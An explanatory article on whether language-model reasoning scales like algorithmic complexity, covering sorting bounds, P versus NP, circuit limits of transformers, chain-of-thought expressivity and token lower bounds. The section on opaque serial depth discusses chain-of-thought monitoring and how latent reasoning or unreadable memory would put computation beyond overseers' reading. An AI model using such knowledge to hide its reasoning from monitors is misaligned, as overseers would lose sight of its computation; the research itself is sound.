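# Whether language-model reasoning scales like algorithmic complexity, and why no comparable theory exists

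## What does complexity analysis predict, and what would the equivalent be for a language model?

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem, and how those amounts grow as the problem gets larger. Its results come from proofs, so a programmer who knows the steps of a method can work out how its running time will grow before running it. Large language models also tend to use more computation on harder questions, because many of them write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. But nobody can yet derive in advance how much reasoning a given model will need, or how often its answer will be right.

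### Counting steps

An algorithm is a procedure specified precisely enough for a machine to carry it out on any input of the right kind. Sorting a list is a problem, any particular list is an instance of it, and merge sort is one algorithm that solves it. Merge sort splits the list into two halves, sorts each half the same way, and merges them by repeatedly comparing their front items and moving the smaller one to the output. To measure how much work merge sort does, an analyst has to choose a problem size (here n, the length of the list) and a basic operation to count (here one comparison between two items).

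Merge sort splits an n-item list in half about log₂ n times, until only single items remain, then merges the sorted halves back together. Merging two sorted halves of the full list takes at most n − 1 comparisons, and all the merges at any one level of splitting take fewer than n in total. The whole sort therefore takes at most n log₂ n comparisons. In *Mergesort*, Sedgewick and Wayne prove this bound for lists of every length. The limit is 9,966 comparisons for 1,000 items and 21,932 for 2,000, so doubling the length of the list slightly more than doubles the maximum number of comparisons.

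In a different problem, subset sum, the task is to decide whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up exactly to a given target. The brute-force method tries every selection. A list of n numbers has 2ⁿ of them, so each added number doubles the work. Twenty numbers give about a million selections and forty give about 1.1 trillion. At 100 million selections a second, a list of 40 would take three hours and a list of 60 about 365 years.

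A faster machine helps little against growth that fast, and even much slower growth can outweigh the advantage of a faster machine. Insertion sort moves each item back past the larger ones until it fits, and the number of comparisons it needs grows as n². Sedgewick and Wayne roughly estimate that insertion sort would take a week to sort a billion items on a supercomputer, while merge sort would take 18 minutes on a laptop.

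Lists of the same length can take different amounts of work. Merging takes fewer steps, for example, when everything in one half is smaller than everything in the other. Computer scientists usually report the worst case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines as the maximum number of basic steps over all inputs of size n. Time complexity is this maximum as a function of n.

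How fast an algorithm's running time grows depends on how problem size is measured. One way to find a factor of a number x is to try dividing x by every smaller number, which takes about x divisions. But computers receive numbers as digits, and each extra digit makes x about ten times larger, so the number of divisions grows exponentially with the number of digits. Euclid's algorithm, which tests whether two numbers share a common factor, needs at most about five divisions per digit, or about 2,000 for two 400-digit numbers.

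Complexity theorists usually care about the rate of growth and ignore constant factors, and they express this in big-O notation. A function f(n) is O(g(n)) if there is some constant c such that f(n) is at most c·g(n) for all large enough n. Merge sort's running time is O(n log n). It is also O(n²), though this is less informative, because big-O gives only an upper bound. Big-Omega gives a lower bound, so f(n) is Ω(g(n)) if it is at least some positive constant times g(n) for all large enough n.

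### The cost of an algorithm and the cost of a problem

A guarantee on the number of steps an algorithm takes is also an upper bound for the problem it solves. If one method can sort a list within a certain number of steps, then sorting that list requires no more than that. Somebody may still find a better method. For the travelling salesman problem (is there a tour of n cities shorter than a given length?), trying every order of the cities means checking up to n! tours. In 1962 Richard Bellman reduced this to roughly 2ⁿn² steps by storing and reusing the answers to smaller subproblems. For 20 cities, that reduces the work from up to 2.4 billion billion tours to about 420 million steps.

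A lower bound is a proof that every method of a given kind needs at least a certain amount of some resource, such as comparisons when sorting a list. A list of n different items can arrive in n! orders, and a sorting algorithm that uses comparisons has to distinguish all of them. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Sorting 1,000 items therefore takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort needs at most 9,966, and the ratio between the two bounds tends to one as n grows, so merge sort's worst case is nearly optimal for large lists.

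The bound holds only for algorithms that sort by comparing items. Sedgewick and Wayne point out that it doesn't apply to radix sort, which reads the items' digits instead.

Upper and lower bounds often don't match, though the list of problems where they do is growing. In November 2026, OpenAI published matching bounds for multiplying two n × n matrices. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25, while the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps.

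A statement like "merge sort is O(n log n)" is a prediction because it covers every possible list, including lists nobody has ever sorted, and follows from the text of the program before anyone runs it. It also barely depends on the hardware. A slower laptop changes only the constant, and even a quite different kind of machine raises the running time to at most a fixed power of the original, which is called a polynomial increase. For example, a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with a tape, can imitate a machine with ordinary random-access memory while at worst cubing the number of steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form as the Invariance Thesis, which holds that all "reasonable" machines can imitate one another with at most a polynomial increase in running time.

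The prediction also has weaknesses. An algorithm that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰·n steps is O(n), but in practice it will never finish. The worst case may also be very rare, so some theorists study the average case instead.

### P, NP and what more time buys

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat it as a rough stand-in for "solvable in practice". NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku as examples. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) puts this informally as whether everything efficiently verifiable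 is efficiently computable.

Most theorists expect that P does not equal NP, but the question is still open. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of the algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many arithmetic operations are needed to compute polynomials. Neither proof settles P versus NP. In RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the results may bring a solution closer, but that it will probably take further ideas.

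A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently found the first natural example in the early 1970s, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Subset sum and the travelling salesman problem are also NP-hard. NP-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than a lower bound, since it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P and NP differ. It also doesn't imply that the running time must double with every added item, as it does for brute force, because running time can grow more slowly than exponentially and still faster than any polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, mentions OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard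 version of the logical-formula problem needs time exponential in the number of variables.

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which establishes, without any unproved assumption, that a machine given sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. For instance, some problems can be solved in n³ time but not in n² time, and the same holds for every other pair of neighbouring powers. The proof constructs a problem whose correct answer for each program is, roughly, the opposite of what that program would output within the smaller time limit. Any program that runs within that limit therefore gives the wrong answer when its input is its own code. It follows that no fixed rate of growth in running time is enough for every solvable problem.

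### How a language model spends computation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models build on the transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer performs a long but fixed sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these weights by having the network predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, usually followed by further rounds that reward good answers, and the weights stay fixed afterward.

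A forward pass is one run of the network. It takes the input text and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A small program around the network then picks one token, often with some randomness. The system adds that token to the end of the input and runs the network again to get the next one, as Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* describes.

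A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use, so about 140 billion for a model that uses 70 billion parameters. Attention to the earlier text adds more operations, and their number grows with the length of that text. The total doesn't depend on how difficult the question is. Given the same amount of text, the network does as much arithmetic to finish "two plus two equals" as to produce the first digit of the product of two forty-digit numbers. That amount is far more than the easy question needs, but it may be far too little for the product, and if the answer has to start with the next token, the model can't do any extra computation first.

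Chain of thought changes this. It is the text a model writes on its way to an answer, and the model can read each token of it when producing the next. In 2022 a Google team showed that asking models for step-by-step solutions let them solve problems that had seemed out of reach, and developers have since trained models to write such steps unasked. Each token in the chain (a reasoning token) brings another forward pass, so the total computation is no longer fixed in advance. More important, the result of one pass becomes input to later ones, so a model can write down a carried digit and use it, much as a person does on paper. To analyze what a single pass can compute without such notes, researchers use circuit classes, the part of complexity theory that deals with shallow parallel computation.

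Tokens look like a natural basic operation to count, and Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat them as one in *LLM Complexity*. A token is a rougher unit than a comparison between two items, because generating one takes more arithmetic in a large model than in a small one, and more late in a long text than early on.

### Four things that people call scaling

People who ask how a model's reasoning "scales" may mean any of four quantities, and a result about one may tell us nothing about the others. The example of adding two n-digit numbers is enough to distinguish them.

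Token complexity is the fewest reasoning tokens with which any machine of a given kind can solve every instance of size n. It is a property of the problem and the kind of machine, and we learn about it by proof. Quanta Magazine notes that the simplest strategy for adding two numbers takes twice as many intermediate steps for 20-digit numbers as for 10-digit numbers. If a transformer can carry out that strategy with a fixed number of tokens per step, the token complexity of addition grows at most in proportion to the number of digits. A lower bound would need a separate argument that no transformer can solve the problem with fewer tokens.

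We measure how many tokens a trained model actually uses by giving it sums and counting the tokens it writes before it stops. It may write 500 tokens where 50 would do, or stop after 20 with a wrong answer. Even if the count rises linearly with n, the length of the sum, that does not show that the model needed that many tokens or that its answers were correct.

We can measure how accuracy changes with problem size by holding the token budget fixed and making the numbers longer. We can measure how it changes with the budget by keeping the numbers at, say, 20 digits and allowing more tokens. Improvement from extra tokens, with the weights unchanged, is called test-time scaling. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a second thousand tokens might greatly improve its accuracy on 20-digit sums, while it still fails on nearly all 200-digit sums at any budget anyone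 has tried.

Wu and colleagues' experiments show how to measure the last three. They gave five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) twelve algorithmic problems, from sorting to subset sum, on lists of 10 to 100 items, with 32 instances at each size. They recorded how much each model wrote. To vary the budget, they had each model write one chain of thought of up to 16,000 tokens, cut it off at a series of earlier points starting from 1,000 tokens, and made the model answer from the text before each cut. This gives accuracy as a function of problem, size and budget, so one can plot accuracy against size at a fixed budget, or against budget at a fixed size.

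### The quantity a theory would have to predict

The closest equivalent of an algorithm's running time can also be read from that surface. For a given problem, Acc(M, n, b) is the share of instances of size n that a trained model M gets right with b reasoning tokens. The required token budget B(M, n, a) is the smallest b for which Acc(M, n, b) is at least the target accuracy a.

Suppose a model reaches 90% accuracy on 10-digit sums with 200 tokens and on 20-digit sums with 450, but never reaches 90% on 40-digit sums, however many tokens it writes. Its required token budget at 90% accuracy is then undefined for 40-digit sums. This can't happen with a correct algorithm such as merge sort, which always produces the right answer given enough time and memory.

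The accuracy target also weakens the link between a model's budget and the token complexity. If a lower bound covers the model's kind of machine and the target is a correct answer on every instance, the budget cannot fall below that bound, but it can if the target is lower. For example, on a yes-or-no question with both answers equally common, a coin toss scores 50% on average with no reasoning tokens. Accuracy also depends on which instances the tester draws, so a model may score well with few tokens because the hard instances are rare. The budget can also exceed the token complexity by any amount, since a proof that some setting of the weights solves a problem with few tokens does not mean that training finds that setting. Quanta Magazine reports the same caution from researchers in the field.

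The closest published measure to this function is Budget, which Wu and colleagues define as the number of tokens a model needs to reach 90% of its own peak accuracy, normalized by that peak. Budget is convenient for ranking problems because it exists even where a model does poorly. But a model whose accuracy peaks at 30% reaches the threshold at 27%, and someone who needs to rely on the answers would probably rather set a target accuracy first and then ask how many tokens the model needs to reach it.

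A theory comparable to complexity analysis would predict B(M, n, a) from a description of the model and the problem. It would give an upper bound, a number of tokens guaranteed to be enough for the model to reach a given accuracy, and a lower bound, a number below which the model cannot reach it. Even the order of growth alone would be very useful. Someone could then predict that a certain model's budget for sorting at 90% accuracy grows as n log n before anyone had tested the model on a list of 1,000 items. We can also estimate the budget for 1,000 items by measuring it at sizes 10 to 100 and fitting a curve, but we would be assuming, without proof, that the curve keeps its shape.

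## What can a language model compute in one pass, and what do reasoning tokens add?

A guarantee that covers every problem size requires a proof, and a proof requires an exact description of the machine. Researchers have used such a description of the transformer to work out which problems a single forward pass can solve and how much a chain of thought adds as it gets longer.

### One pass is wide and shallow

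A transformer is a stack with a fixed number of layers. Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, has 26 layers in its one-billion-parameter version and 62 in its 27-billion version. Each token has its own list of numbers, which every layer updates in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network then transforms each token's numbers separately. A layer processes all the tokens in parallel, but it needs the output of the layer below it. The top layer's results can't return to the bottom layer during the same pass. This limits the pass's serial depth, which is the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before.

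Some problems seem to need a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before. For example, suppose there are n numbered boxes, each containing a slip with the number of some box. The task is to start at box 1, move to the box named on its slip, and continue this way to find which box you reach after n moves. A person would open the boxes one at a time, because the next box is unknown until the current one is open. If each layer can look up one slip, a 26-layer network that follows the slips one at a time can make 26 moves in one pass.

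A machine that can look at all the boxes at once needs far fewer rounds than moves. In the first round, it works out where two moves from each box lead. In the second, it joins these two-move jumps into four-move jumps, and each later round doubles the length again. Ten rounds cover 1,024 moves, and twenty cover about a million. But the number of rounds still grows with n, while the number of layers stays the same.

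### Circuits and the class TC⁰

Researchers turn this intuition into a theorem by comparing the transformer with a Boolean circuit, which is a network of gates joined by wires, with no loops. Each wire carries a 0 or a 1, and each gate computes a simple function of its inputs, such as AND, OR or NOT. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Size corresponds to the total work, and depth to the time the work takes with enough processors to run every gate as soon as its inputs are ready.

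A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. They also require a single simple program to generate the whole family, a condition called uniformity. Without it, someone could build the right answers into each circuit by hand, and the family could solve problems that no algorithm can.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether at least a given number of its inputs are 1. Constant depth means that the longest path through the circuit doesn't grow with the number of input bits. Even with this limit, TC⁰ includes multiplying two long numbers and adding up a long list of them. Without threshold gates, the circuits can solve only a smaller class of problems, AC⁰. AC⁰ circuits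 provably cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an even number of 1s.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC⁰ when its numbers have on the order of log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. That is about enough bits to write down a position in the text. The proof replaces each part of the network with a threshold circuit. Each layer multiplies, divides and sums numbers of this length, which constant-depth threshold circuits can do. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has constant depth.

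A single pass, then, almost certainly can't solve the box problem for every n. The problem is among the hardest in L, the class of problems that a machine can solve with memory proportional to log n on top of the input itself. For the boxes, the machine only has to remember the current box and the number of moves so far. A single pass could solve the problem for every n only if TC⁰ contained all of L. Theorists don't expect that it does, and the transformer papers assume without proof that it doesn't. Under similar assumptions, a single pass cannot always decide whether a set of if-then rules is consistent. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, though they call this idea speculative. Parallelism also makes training on huge amounts of text affordable.

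### What written steps add

A chain of thought makes the shortcut unnecessary. The model writes down the number of the current box. On the next pass, it uses attention to find that box in the input, then writes down the number from the box's slip. Each pass does one easy lookup, and n passes make n moves if each box number fits in one token. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes writing a token as resetting the token's depth to zero, because the result enters the network again at the bottom layer.

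How much this helps depends on the length of the chain. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write CoT(t) for the problems that some transformer can solve with on the order of t reasoning tokens, where t may depend on n. They proved three relations:

- TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t): any problem that a Turing machine solves in t steps, some transformer solves with about t tokens.
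- CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n): a Turing machine can imitate the transformer with memory proportional to t + log n.
- CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors: the imitation takes at most about that long.

In the first proof, each token stands for one step of the Turing machine and records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved along its tape. No token holds the whole tape, so the transformer finds the symbol at the current position by adding up the recorded moves to get that position, then attending to the most recent token that records a write there. In the other two proofs, a Turing machine simulates the transformer. It can store the t tokens and recompute each pass from them with very little extra memory. It runs n + t passes, and each attends to at most n + t tokens, so the total time is at most about (n + t)².

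With about log n tokens, the memory bound keeps a transformer inside L, so the gain over a single pass is at most small. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a problem that so short a chain would help solve. For models that store numbers in fixed-point form, Li and colleagues lowered the upper bound to TC⁰ itself. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1, for example, allow only 1,024 chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. When the chain grows only as log n, the number of possible chains is polynomial in n, so the circuit stays small and its depth constant. A chain that short therefore doesn't solve the box problem either.

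A transformer can recognize every regular language with about n reasoning tokens. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can identify by reading from left to right once. Tracking five cups while someone swaps them n times is one such task, since five cups have only 120 possible orders. At each step, the transformer looks up the next input symbol and writes the new state as a token. Some regular languages can't be recognized in a single pass, unless TC⁰ is larger than theorists think. The first relation goes beyond regular languages and covers everything a Turing machine can do in linear time.

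About n² reasoning tokens are enough to decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The first relation shows that they can solve every problem in P, and the third shows that they can't solve any others. This was the first exact match between a kind of transformer and a standard complexity class.

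The match with P means that written steps are still subject to the classical limits. If P and NP differ, no transformer can solve every instance of subset sum with polynomially many tokens. The relations are less informative about a particular problem because they leave a gap between t and t². Closing that gap takes separate arguments about the minimum number of tokens the problem requires.

In 2019, Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic proved more broadly that an idealized transformer that reads its own output is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough steps. Quanta Magazine describes this result as a starting point that probably overestimated what transformers can do. The proof relied on numbers of unlimited precision, and a single such number can store a computer's entire memory. The 2023 construction needs only about log(n + t)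 bits per number because it keeps the memory in the written text. It also shows how many tokens a computation takes, which Turing-completeness alone does not.

### One gate per token

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion through circuits. They proved that T reasoning tokens are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates, however deep it is. Each token is the output of one gate, which the transformer computes by attending to the gate's two inputs, already in the text, and combining them. The numbers can have a fixed number of bits, but the vector for each token has to lengthen as log n, where n is the input length, and the weights may differ for each n.

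They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One task was to give the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five. Models that wrote out the partial results learned the task. To test whether a chain helps only by giving the model more correct answers to learn from, the researchers also trained models to predict the partial results without being able to read them back. On the three tasks that resist parallel methods, these models always did worse than the ones with a chain, and the difference was largest for networks with few layers. This is good evidence that the written steps help by adding serial computation. The fourth task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by seven, is in TC⁰, and shallow networks did well on it for inputs of moderate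 length without reading any steps back.

### Blank tokens and extra layers

Reasoning tokens might help only because each one adds computation, regardless of what it contains. Blank tokens can test this because they add computation without content. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers given an input followed by polynomially many copies of a meaningless symbol can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. The blanks provide working space (for an input of length n, n² blanks are enough to give every pair of input positions its own token), but they add no depth because the transformer processes them all in the same pass. This is consistent with an early experiment in which models that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than models that answered at once.

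Results in this field used to depend on small choices in how researchers modelled the network. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with enough blank tokens, precision and depth still affect what a transformer can compute. A transformer whose numbers have a fixed number of bits reaches only AC⁰, while one whose precision grows as log n reaches TC⁰. The exact form of attention makes no difference, and neither does the network's width as long as each token has enough bits to encode its position.

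A looped transformer gets more serial depth another way, by running the same block of layers several times before producing a token. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that about log n repetitions are enough to recognize any regular language and to decide whether two points in a network are connected. Both problems have shortcuts like the one for the boxes, in which each round doubles the distance covered. The length of a chain of thought has to grow faster than log n to solve them. Fewer repetitions would probably not be enough for connectivity. For sparse networks, every known method that spreads the work over many machines with small memories seems to take at least on the order of log n rounds, and researchers conjecture that none can do better (*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, 2024).

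The same constructions work for ordinary transformers if the input is short enough. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, 32 layers are enough for connectivity in networks of up to 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for up to 2.1 billion. Every two extra layers double the size of the network that a single pass can handle. No context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) could hold a description of 2.1 billion points. So for problems with a good parallel shortcut, the TC⁰ limit may never matter in practice, provided the model has learned the shortcut. The limit matters more for problems with no known shortcut, such as repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder each time.

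Transformers can also combine blank tokens with loops. With polynomially many blanks and a number of repetitions that grows as some power of log n, they can solve the problems in NC, the class that a parallel computer with polynomially many processors can solve in time that grows as a power of log n. Most theorists think that P contains problems outside NC. If so, transformers with a chain of thought can solve some problems that these looped transformers can't.

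### What the proofs assume

All the positive results are about expressivity, which is what a network could compute with ideal weights. Training may not produce such weights. The limits hold for all weights, including trained ones.

Both kinds of result describe what happens as n grows without bound. They usually let the precision grow with n, and they let the context grow to fit the input and the chain. A real model uses 16- or 32-bit numbers and has a maximum context length. A limit that appears only for large enough n may lie beyond any input the model will ever receive, as the connectivity figures show. This is one reason the results don't provide a theory of real models.

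The proofs also assume that the transformer writes the token with the highest score at every step, and that this token is always right. A real model that misreads one slip goes to the wrong box and may never get back to the correct path. In these proofs, solving a problem means answering every instance correctly. The computer scientist Daniel Hsu told Quanta Magazine that a transformer might handle special cases of an "impossible" problem perfectly well.

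Most of the constructions also use a simplified form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. Ordinary attention gives every token some weight. It can approximate the simplified form on inputs of any fixed length, but with fixed settings the approximation breaks down on longer inputs. Svete and colleagues proved that ordinary attention can match the simplified form exactly if its settings may change with the length of the input.

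### Opaque serial depth

For a model that already exists, "constant depth" is not very informative, because the constant could be ten or ten million. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind give a number for the constant in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They are interested in oversight, because people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought only if the model has to write its reasoning down.

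Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through something a person can read. The definition represents the network as a circuit whose wires carry numbers of fixed precision. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or applies a reasonably smooth function to one number. The depth of a function is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it, among circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which are shallow but too large for any computer to store. Some points in the computation, usually the tokens, are marked as readable, and only the depth between one readable point and the next counts.

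Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and applies a simple function to the result (one step), which makes 2.
- The second multiplies each of its four inputs by a weight (one step), adds up the four products in pairs (two steps) and applies the function again (one step), which makes 4.
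- The output multiplies four values by weights (one step) and adds them up (two steps), which makes 3.

The total is 9. Most of a large model's depth comes from the same kind of addition. Adding k numbers in pairs takes log₂ k steps, rounded up, so adding 1,152 numbers takes 11 steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has a depth of 4,370 + 8 log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Attention covers only the latest 512 tokens in 22 of the 26 layers, each of which adds 169 steps. The other four layers cover the whole text, and each adds 181 steps at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Reading the input and choosing the output add 48, for a total of 4,490. The 27-billion-parameter version has a depth of 11,662 at its maximum length of 128,000 tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smaller model and 20 to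 the larger.

The same method shows how depth grows in other designs. In this table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of values the network holds for each token, and T is the number of tokens.

| Design | How information travels between passes | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Written tokens | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state that moves from token to token | O((L + T) log D) |
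| Latent chain of thought | The top layer's numbers return as input in place of a token | O(L·K(log T + log D)) for K latent steps |
| Text diffusion | Readable drafts of the whole text | Depth of one pass |
| Lasting unreadable memory | Stored numbers that later runs read and update | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

The depth in the row for latent chains of thought is correct only if nobody can interpret the numbers the model feeds back. If researchers learned to read them, the depth would fall to that of a single pass.

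These figures are all upper bounds, because finding the shallowest circuit for a network would mean searching through all possible circuits, which is probably infeasible. An automatic calculator that the researchers released gives 5,728 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, 28% more than the calculation by hand. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues lowered the bound for that model to 1,954 in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), mostly by letting a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values. Depths are therefore comparable only if gates are counted in the same way.

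An upper bound on the depth of one pass shows that the pass cannot perform a computation that requires a longer chain of sequential steps. Applying this to a practical task also requires a lower bound on the depth that the task needs, and such bounds are very hard to prove. A large depth also doesn't show that a model reasons at length within a pass. Sheffield and colleagues count about 12,200 steps in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, that come from repeatedly rescaling sets of 16 numbers. Those steps use no learned weights, so they can hardly contain any reasoning.

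By their count, no open-weight model that reasons in written text has a depth above 17,000. Depth in these models has grown only as about the fourth root of the number of parameters in use, so doubling it would take about 16 times as many parameters. They also report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have added serial computation mainly by having models write more. But a model that took 1,000 steps in a latent chain of thought would have 1,000 times the opaque depth of a single pass.

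## How many reasoning tokens does a problem require?

The results above show how much a transformer can do with a chain of a given length. To find the shortest chain that can solve a given problem, theorists need a lower bound that holds for every transformer, whatever its weights.

### Borrowing a bound from running time

One such proof starts from the fact that an ordinary computer can run a transformer. Suppose a model solved every instance of a problem with c reasoning tokens, and each forward pass took about n² steps. Running the model would then be an algorithm that takes about c·n² steps. So if every algorithm for the problem needs at least t(n) steps, c can't be smaller than about t(n)/n². Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, set out this simulation argument. A problem that needs n³ steps, for example, needs a chain of about n tokens. (If the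 chain grows much longer than the input, each pass costs more than n², and the bound gets weaker.)

The argument implies that no chain of polynomial length is enough for NP-hard problems unless P = NP. Together with the time hierarchy theorem, it also shows that for any power of n, some problems need chains that grow at least that fast.

The argument is of almost no use for everyday problems. It requires a proven lower bound on running time, and as Tomlinson and colleagues note, hardly any specific problems have a proven bound above about n steps, roughly the time it takes to read the input. Dividing n by n² gives a bound of less than one token. A more useful bound has to use something specific about how transformers work.

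### The information that crosses a cut

A language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. It therefore has to process the first half of a list without knowing what is in the second half. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, built an abstract machine around this restriction and called it the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. Cut the input at any point into a prefix and a suffix. The machine computes its answer at the end of the suffix, and information about the prefix can get there in two ways:

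- A summary of the prefix, at most a bits long, which the machine has to compute without knowing the suffix. The number a is the prefix bandwidth.
- Exact copies of up to b tokens from the prefix. The machine can use the suffix to choose them, but it has to score each prefix token separately. The number b is the attention bandwidth.

The machine has no other resource limits. It can do unlimited computation on each side of the cut, and it knows the exact position of every token, but it has to give the right answer wherever the cut falls.

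Deciding whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s (parity) needs only a one-bit summary and no copied tokens. Looking up the item at a position named at the end of the input needs one copied token and no summary. Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s (majority) is harder because the summary has to include a count, which takes about log₂ n bits for a string of length n. Schnabel and colleagues proved that a summary that grows more slowly than log n is not enough, even if the number of copied tokens grows almost as fast as n.

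They call a problem BAPO-easy if constant bandwidths a and b are enough for every n, and BAPO-hard otherwise. They hypothesize that real language models behave as if both bandwidths were small constants, and so fail on BAPO-hard problems when they have to answer immediately.

To model a chain of thought, Tomlinson and colleagues run the machine once for each token, with the same bandwidths every time, and add each new token to the text. Token complexity is the number of tokens that the best constant-bandwidth machine writes on its worst input of size n. The best machine can differ for each n. The machine's vocabulary can't grow faster than the vocabulary of the input, because otherwise a single token could store a count of any size.

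### Why majority takes about n tokens

The proof for majority uses the pigeonhole principle. If there are more prefixes than possible summaries, at least two prefixes must have the same summary. For example, a one-bit summary has only two possible values, so at least two of the prefixes 111, 011 and 001 must share one. If those are 111 and 011, adding the suffix 001 to both gives 111001, which has a majority of 1s, and 011001, which has three of each. A machine whose answer depends only on the summary and the suffix gives both strings the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. For each of the other two pairs, there is also a suffix that makes the correct answers differ.

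The machine can also copy b tokens, which might reveal the difference. To prevent this, the proof adds the same padding to all the prefixes. The padding has equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so it doesn't affect the majority. Since the proof can use different padding for each machine, it arranges the bits so that the machine's highest attention scores always fall on padding. The copied tokens are then the same for both strings too.

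Each reasoning token lets the machine copy another b tokens, so the padding required grows in proportion to the length of the chain. The cut stays where it was, so the whole chain is in the suffix and the summary doesn't change. At each step the machine has identical information about the two strings, so it writes the same token for both and gives the same answer. If the chain grew more slowly than n, a long enough input would have room for all the padding, and the machine would make a mistake. The chain must therefore grow at least in proportion to n.

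The construction gives a minimum of about n/(4·4ᵃ·b) reasoning tokens, which may be a tiny fraction of n. The minimum is n/16 if a and b are both 1, but only about n/4,000,000 if the summary has ten bits (a = 10) and b is still 1. A ten-bit summary can count up to 1,023, so a machine with that bandwidth can solve majority on any string of up to 1,023 bits without reasoning tokens.

### Bounds for three problems, and a loophole

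Tomlinson and colleagues proved similar lower bounds for two more BAPO-hard problems and looked for short chains that solve all three.

| Problem | Size | Tokens needed | Tokens that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: are there more 1s than 0s? | n bits | Ω(n) | O(n log n) |
| Triplet matching: do two numbers in the list, plus the last one, add up to a multiple of a given number? | n numbers | Ω(n) | O(n) |
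| Reachability: is there a route between two points along one-way links? | n points, m links | Ω(m) | O(n²) |

For majority, the machine rewrites a running count in binary after each bit, which takes about log n tokens per bit. For triplet matching, it writes down the one partner that would complete a triplet with each number, then checks whether that partner is in the list, which takes two tokens per number. For reachability, it explores the network one point at a time and rewrites the list of points still to visit at each step. The two bounds for reachability meet if most pairs of points have a link, but they are far apart in a sparse network. With 1,000 points and 3,000 links, they are 3,000 and a million tokens, ignoring constant factors.

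Some BAPO-hard problems can be solved with a chain shorter than their input. One example is pointer chasing, the box problem from the previous section. It is BAPO-hard if the number of moves grows with the number of boxes, but k moves take only k tokens. With 10,000 boxes and 100 moves, 100 tokens are enough.

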